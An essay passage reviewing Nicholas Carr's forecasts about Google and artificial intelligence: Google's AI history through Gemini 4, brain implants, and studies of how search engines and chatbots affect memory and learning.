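In his 2007 lecture, Page argued that AI would be simpler than people expected. He said human DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, which is smaller than any modern operating system. Because DNA includes the instructions for starting up a brain, he reasoned, the brain's basic algorithms are probably not very complicated. He predicted that AI would take "a lot of computation" and relatively little clever theoretical work.

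The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one Page drew. DNA limits how complicated the brain's starting instructions can be, but not what a person learns afterwards. A short program can also still be hard to find. Even so, modern AI fits the general picture fairly well, since it combines a comparatively simple training procedure with vast amounts of computing and data.

More data alone would not have been enough. Matt Mahoney, who worked on text compression, replied to jabo... that Google might recognise sensible sentences by looking for exact matches. He estimated that matches become unlikely beyond about three words with one gigabyte of text, and beyond about five with ten terabytes. Ten terabytes is 10,000 times as much text, so each extra word requires roughly 100 times more. At that rate, matching ten words would take ten billion times as much text as matching five. A system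 that handles whole sentences therefore has to generalise from the text it has, and researchers had to find network designs that did this well.

Brin later gave algorithms more credit than Page had in his prediction. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI's progress over the previous decade or so than larger scale had. He thought people noticed scale more because companies were visibly buying chips and building data centres.

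### Carr's technical forecast

Carr correctly predicted the main change when he told Xconomy that programming would be "much more along biological lines, where we train computers to see patterns". In January 2008, that was a better guide to the next two decades than Bray's review.

Carr was wrong about the Semantic Web, a plan to label online information so that computers can connect facts without human help. A restaurant's page, for example, would carry a hidden label telling software that "9" was its opening hour and not its street number. Carr expected such labels to help computers think and make decisions. Labels remain useful for things like opening hours, but language models acquired most of their abilities from ordinary text. Even at the time, Boulton reported that most analysts expected only a small part of the plan to happen.

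Carr gives a better clue in *The Big Switch* when he describes researchers whose program could read sentences on Web pages and extract some meaning "without requiring any tags from programmers". Bray quoted this as an example of Carr's credulity and added, "Stop the presses!" The program was probably as basic as Bray supposed, but reading unlabelled text turned out to be the more important line of research.

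Carr's expectation that AI would not replicate human intelligence has also held up reasonably well. Neural networks were originally modeled loosely on the brain, but they learn from far more text than any person reads. Mahoney estimated that the average person is exposed to about a gigabyte of text, and the Harvard books alone contain several hundred times that. Their abilities are also uneven. In December 2025 Brin said that AI was still "periodically dumb enough" to need supervision, and occasionally brilliant. Carr was too cautious, however, in expecting computers to think only "in some rudimentary way".

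### From Google Brain to Gemini 4

Google began the Google Brain project in 2011, using its data and network of computers to train large neural networks. Brin, who ran the division that housed it, recalls letting the engineer Jeff Dean do whatever he wanted. When Dean reported that the system could tell cats from dogs, Brin replied with something like "okay, cool". In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

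Google's most important contribution came in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, a new design for neural networks. Google Translate had been making mistakes with sentences like "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." Its French translation used the feminine pronoun, as though the street were tired, probably because "street" was the nearer noun. A transformer relates every word in a sentence to every other word, however far apart they are. It can do much of this work in parallel, so developers could train much larger models by adding more chips.

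OpenAI made more of the transformer than Google did. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had worked at Google, saw the transformer's potential as soon as Google's paper came out, and OpenAI used the design to build GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Brin now says that Google "messed up" by not taking the paper seriously enough and by spending too little on computing to develop the idea. He says Google was also afraid to release a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things. Google released its chatbot Bard and then its Gemini models in 2023.

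These years complicate Carr's claim that Google was serious about AI. Google had the ambition, the money, the computers and eventually the key invention, yet it let OpenAI, a much smaller company, go first. Google had an established product and so had more to lose from an unreliable new one, which may be why OpenAI found it easier to take the risk.

Brin has since returned to work on Gemini. In a February 2025 memo to staff, reported by the *New York Times*, he wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun. But at Stanford that December, he said nobody knew whether intelligence had a ceiling, or what AI might be able to do that people could not.

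Google DeepMind partly answered the second question on 2 December 2026, when it posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Class groups measure how far certain number systems depart from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital (December 2026), a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. In 2000 Page had expected AI to answer questions because almost everything was on the Web, but this proof was not there for a search engine to find.

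Google is no longer the only company with this goal. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October 2026, when only selected users had access to the model. In its November ranking, the newly released Gemini 4 Neon came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Carr expected search to pay for artificial intelligence, as it did at Google, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI started as a search company.

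## The merging of human and machine intelligence

Page and Brin wanted to build artificial intelligence and connect it to people's brains. Carr took this physical merger seriously in *The Big Switch*, but he worried more about a mental one, in which people hand over parts of their thinking to computers and come to think as computers do. Carr thought the mental merger had already begun, because it requires only habitual computer use, not an implant.

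### Google in the brain

Brin described the physical merger several times. Carr quotes him telling *Newsweek* in 2004 that people would be better off with "all the world's information directly attached to your brain". Rough Type's *The leap* reprints an exchange from the same year in which *Playboy* asked Brin whether Google's goal was to connect the world's knowledge directly to people's minds. He said it was to get "as close as possible" to that. *The Google Story*, a 2005 book about the company, ends with Brin imagining "a little version of Google that you just plug into your brain". Carr replied in Rough Type's *Your brain on Google*, "Plug me in, Sergey. I'm ready to be debugged."

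Page was just as direct in a conversation that the journalist Steven Levy recorded in *In the Plex*, his book on Google. "Eventually you'll have the implant," Page said, in a passage quoted on the blog Afflictor. The implant would supply the answer whenever its owner thought about a fact. Page also imagined a version without surgery. The New York Review of Books quotes him in 2004 describing a phone that "whispers the answer into your ear", which a voice assistant and earphones now do fairly well. The founders mentioned these hopes in interviews, and none describes a product Google was building.

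Carr feared that a connected brain would be open to control from outside. A high-school student who had read "iGod" in class shared that fear because of hackers, and quoted its line "We will become programmable, too" in a comment on Rough Type's *"Is Google Making Us Stupid?": sources and notes*. The New York Review essay describes a more ordinary problem, that a search engine acts as an editor. It ranks pages by its makers' idea of what matters and, since December 2009, by what it has recorded about each user. People reading results on a screen can see where an answer came from and look at the next one, but they would find it harder to question an answer that arrived as a thought.

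In 2016 Carr judged that twelve years of progress in computing had brought this merger no closer, and that nobody had any idea how to achieve it. He was too dismissive about getting signals out of the brain. In 2011 it was news that a paralysed woman could move a cursor by thinking, using a brain–computer interface (a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer) tested at Brown University. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), by Nicholas Card and colleagues, described a 45-year-old man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of the nerve disease ALS. Surgeons put 256 electrodes into the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tried to talk, software translated the brain activity into speech sounds and then into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It got 97.5 percent of the words right over eight months, and he could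 converse at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first brain implant into a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, uses it to move a cursor. He reached 8 bits per second on a test that combines speed and accuracy, while Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The company had 21 people in its trials by January 2026.

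These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and they send signals out of the brain. Brin and Page wanted to put knowledge into it. Nobody has used an implant to give a person a fact they had not learned, so Carr's verdict still looks right on that point. A cochlear implant sends sound to the nerves of a deaf person's inner ear, but the user still has to listen to a sentence and understand it.

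Michael Chorost, a writer with cochlear implants, wants everyone's brain to be connected to the Internet, but his own example inadvertently shows how far away this is. He imagines an implant that detects when its owner sees a cat and sends the letters C-A-T to a friend's implant, which activates the friend's memory of a cat. The friend would not learn the cat's breed, its colour or what it was doing, and the New York Review essay notes that a phone call would tell her more.

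### Thinking like a machine

Carr told SEO Book in February 2008 that people who let machines take over parts of their thinking start to think like machines, and he called this "the greatest danger posed by the Net". He said computers would get a little smarter and people a little dumber until "eventually we meet somewhere in the middle".

Near the end of *The Big Switch*, in a passage that Lucas quotes in New Left Review, Carr writes that the Net "stresses immediacy, simultaneity, contingency, subjectivity, disposability, and, above all, speed". He argues that people who use it for hours a day get a lot of practice at finding things quickly and less at concentrating. Because practice changes the brain, they bring the same habits to a book or a problem when the computer is off. He told Xconomy that the most important danger was to people's sense of personal identity, because they would start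 using the computer's fast, automated methods to define themselves.

The interviewer was more hopeful, suggesting that blogging tools were like giving paint and canvas to far more people and might produce more Michelangelos. Carr expected fewer, saying that great art takes slow thought and that the Net was training people to treat what they found there as disposable.

Carr also worried that people's idea of understanding would change. In Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind*, he responded to a London talk in which Page had again imagined a search engine that understood everything. Carr asked whether people who relied on such tools would come to separate understanding from "the individual thinker". Suppose a student looks up why most coasts have two high tides a day and copies out a correct explanation. She has the answer, but she may have no idea what would happen if the Earth had a second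 moon, which someone who understood tides could at least begin to work out.

### Kelly and Weizenbaum

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, made much the same forecast as Carr and was delighted by it. In *We Are the Web*, Kelly (2005) described the Internet and its users as a single Machine that people were teaching with every click. He estimated that web pages had about a trillion links between them. The brain had about 100 times as many connections, but unlike the Machine, it was not doubling in size every few years. People already found it easier to search for something a third time than to remember it, he wrote, so the Machine would become their memory and then their identity. He predicted that by 2015 many people would feel "as if they'd had a lobotomy" when cut off from it.

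Kelly's forecast of dependence isn't enough to support Carr's fear that people will lose an ability and not get it back. People who wear glasses depend on them, but the glasses don't weaken their eyes. Similarly, someone who feels lost without a search engine may still think as well as ever with one, or even without one after a few days' adjustment.

Their disagreement became public in April 2008, after the death of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that many users became convinced it felt empathy, and he spent much of the rest of his life warning about dependence on computers. In *Eliza's World*, Carr (2008) praised Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* for its argument that computers impose a mechanistic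 point of view on their users, which can crowd out more human ones.

Kelly replied by taking a passage in which Weizenbaum warned that the computer had become indispensable and perhaps irreversible, and changing "computer" to "printing". The passage still made sense. Kelly thought literacy and printing had improved people, "even though we left something behind", so he saw no reason to fear a technology just because it was pervasive and irreversible.

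This is a good answer to the passage Kelly chose but a weaker one to Carr, who complained about the particular habits that computers encourage. Kelly's substitution doesn't show that printing encouraged the same habits. Kelly also concedes that each new medium displaces an older way of thinking.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, drew a more practical lesson from Weizenbaum. He said that people who put too much faith in computers lose touch with reality, and gave the example of Wall Street traders whose models had helped them deceive themselves. Medical researchers learn to use control groups and replicate their results, and Lanier wanted computer science students to learn a similar scepticism. On his account, people can correct the mistake and still use computers. Carr was less hopeful, and told SEO Book that he doubted the change in how people think could be reversed.

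### From "iGod" to the Atlantic essay

Carr says in his notes that "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", his essay in the July/August 2008 *Atlantic*, builds particularly on "iGod". The essay made the argument famous and added Carr's own experience. He wrote that he used to spend hours reading a long book, but that his concentration now drifted after two or three pages.

Carr supported his argument with examples of tools that changed their users. Friedrich Nietzsche bought a typewriter in 1882 because his sight was failing, and a friend noticed that his prose became more telegraphic. People who owned clocks began to eat and sleep by the hour instead of when they felt hungry or tired. Frederick Winslow Taylor timed factory workers with a stopwatch to find the "one best method" for every task, and Carr thought Google was doing the same for the work of the mind. He added that Google earned more when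 people clicked more, so it had no reason to encourage slow reading. That explains why companies might encourage skimming, but it doesn't show whether skimming leaves readers unable to read any other way.

The essay begins and ends with HAL, the computer in *2001*. HAL pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting its memory circuits and says it can feel its mind going. Carr was struck by the contrast between HAL's pleading and the behavior of the people in the film, who show almost no emotion and seem to follow a script. He took the film to mean that when people rely on computers to understand the world, "it is our own intelligence that flattens into artificial intelligence".

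HAL is a memorable but odd example of flat intelligence, since Carr finds it the most human character in the film. He describes machine thinking as a series of discrete steps that someone can isolate, measure and optimise. That described most software in 2008, but it fits language models much less well, because they can write a hesitant letter or an ambiguous poem. A person could now hand over a great deal of thinking without sounding mechanical, which would make the change harder to notice.

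Carr expected to be accused of nostalgia. He says Socrates was right to fear that writing would weaken memory but failed to foresee what writing would add. Among Carr's critics, Scott Rosenberg said he still read as he had as a teenager working through Tolstoy, and John Battelle said he could feel his brain "light up" as he followed links. Michael Merzenich, a pioneer of research on how experience changes the brain, agreed with Carr that quick searching engages the brain less deeply. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, first dismissed Carr's essay but later said he worried that constant interruption was affecting deeper thinking.

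### Testing the claim

Carr admitted that anecdotes don't prove much and that long-term experiments did not yet exist. His best evidence was a University College London study of computer logs from two research sites. Visitors typically read one or two pages of an article or book before leaving, and rarely came back to a source. But the logs could not show what people did with saved articles, or whether the same people had read differently ten years earlier. Scholars in a library also flick through many books before they choose one.

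Brain research is not decisive either. Lucas recounts Carr's later example of London taxi drivers, who tend to have a larger posterior hippocampus, a region that supports their knowledge of the streets, and a smaller anterior one. This shows that practice can have a downside, but not that an hour of searching has one, since every skill, including reading, changes the brain.

The first well-known experiments came in 2011, when Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, 60 people typed trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, people were better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement itself. The researchers concluded that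 people were "becoming symbiotic with our computer tools". Carr quotes this in *Minds like sieves*, on his blog Rough Type, and asks what happens to the self when its memories move to a shared database.

Attempts to replicate the team's findings have had mixed results. In the team's first experiment, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard questions, suggesting that the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. J. N. Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have reason to trust that saving works reliably. That seems more like a sensible decision about what to memorise than a failing memory. The finding also concerns facts people had just typed, so it is little evidence of how well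 they can learn when they want to.

Artificial intelligence allows a harder test because it can take over reasoning as well as remembering. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave hints their teachers had designed, and a third with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

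Students who use a chatbot can do better during a task but learn less from it, much as Carr would expect. But changing the chatbot's instructions removed most of the harm, which he would not have expected. The exam came at the end of each session, so it measured what students had learned that day, not whether they had become worse at learning.

Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have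 done better anyway.

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 physics students at Harvard took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The researchers had instructed the tutor to go one step at a time and not give away the whole solution. Judging by tests straight after the lessons, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and most spent less time. The result is strong because the study compared the tutor with a well-taught class in which students worked through problems together. As in Turkey, though, the study covered only one day's material.

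*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, comes closest to testing for a lasting effect. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Some months later, 18 of the 54 came back and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brain activity showed weaker connections than that of people who had practised without it. The sample is very small, and the result may only mean that the ChatGPT users had practised less, in which case more practice might remove the difference.

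These experiments support a modest version of Carr's claim. People learn less when a machine does the part of the work they would have learned from, and they can learn more when it makes them do that part themselves. None of them shows that people come to think like machines or lose the ability to think deeply after years of use.

### Flame and filament

In the book's epilogue, which Rough Type's *Flame and filament* reprints, Carr gives a reason why such a loss might be hard to detect. Tim Bray, who disliked much of the book, called the epilogue "a perfect little two-page jewel" in ongoing's *The Big Shift* (2008).

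The epilogue is about the wick, which gave people a small, steady flame for thousands of years. Families used to gather around the fire or the lamp in the evening. Electric light was cleaner and safer, but once every room had it, people began to spend their evenings apart. They gained privacy and independence, but families lost some of their closeness. By 2008, few living people could remember life before the bulb. Carr expected the memory of life before computers to disappear in the same way towards the end of this century. As older generations die, he writes, they take their knowledge of what was lost with them, and "only the sense of what was gained remains".

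In The Cynefin Co's *the illusion that where we are is where we were meant to be*, an advance reader replied that books had almost destroyed oral storytelling and that the Internet might bring it back. He thought its fragments suited human memory better than formal articles did. His point also complicates Kelly's confidence that literacy made people better off, since the people who make that judgement can all read. Carr has the opposite problem, because he grew up with books and may value concentration partly for that reason.

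The difficulty is also practical. An experiment can assign people to use a chatbot for an afternoon, but not throughout childhood. Once nearly everyone uses a technology, the few people left for comparison tend to be older or unusual in other ways. Schools may also stop testing a skill that no longer seems useful. Asking people what skills they have lost won't help much if they never had them. Even the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot, and lost only a few hours of practice, did not think they had learned less.

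Carr's epilogue includes a German diarist who could compare electric light with candlelight. In 1944, nightly air raids forced him back to candles, and he noticed that objects had a more marked profile in the weaker light and seemed more real. He had grown so used to electric light that he hadn't known what it took away until it went out. Researchers could try something similar by having people who grew up online read without a connection for several months, then testing how well they follow a long argument. But these people would have only months of practice at something earlier readers had done since childhood.
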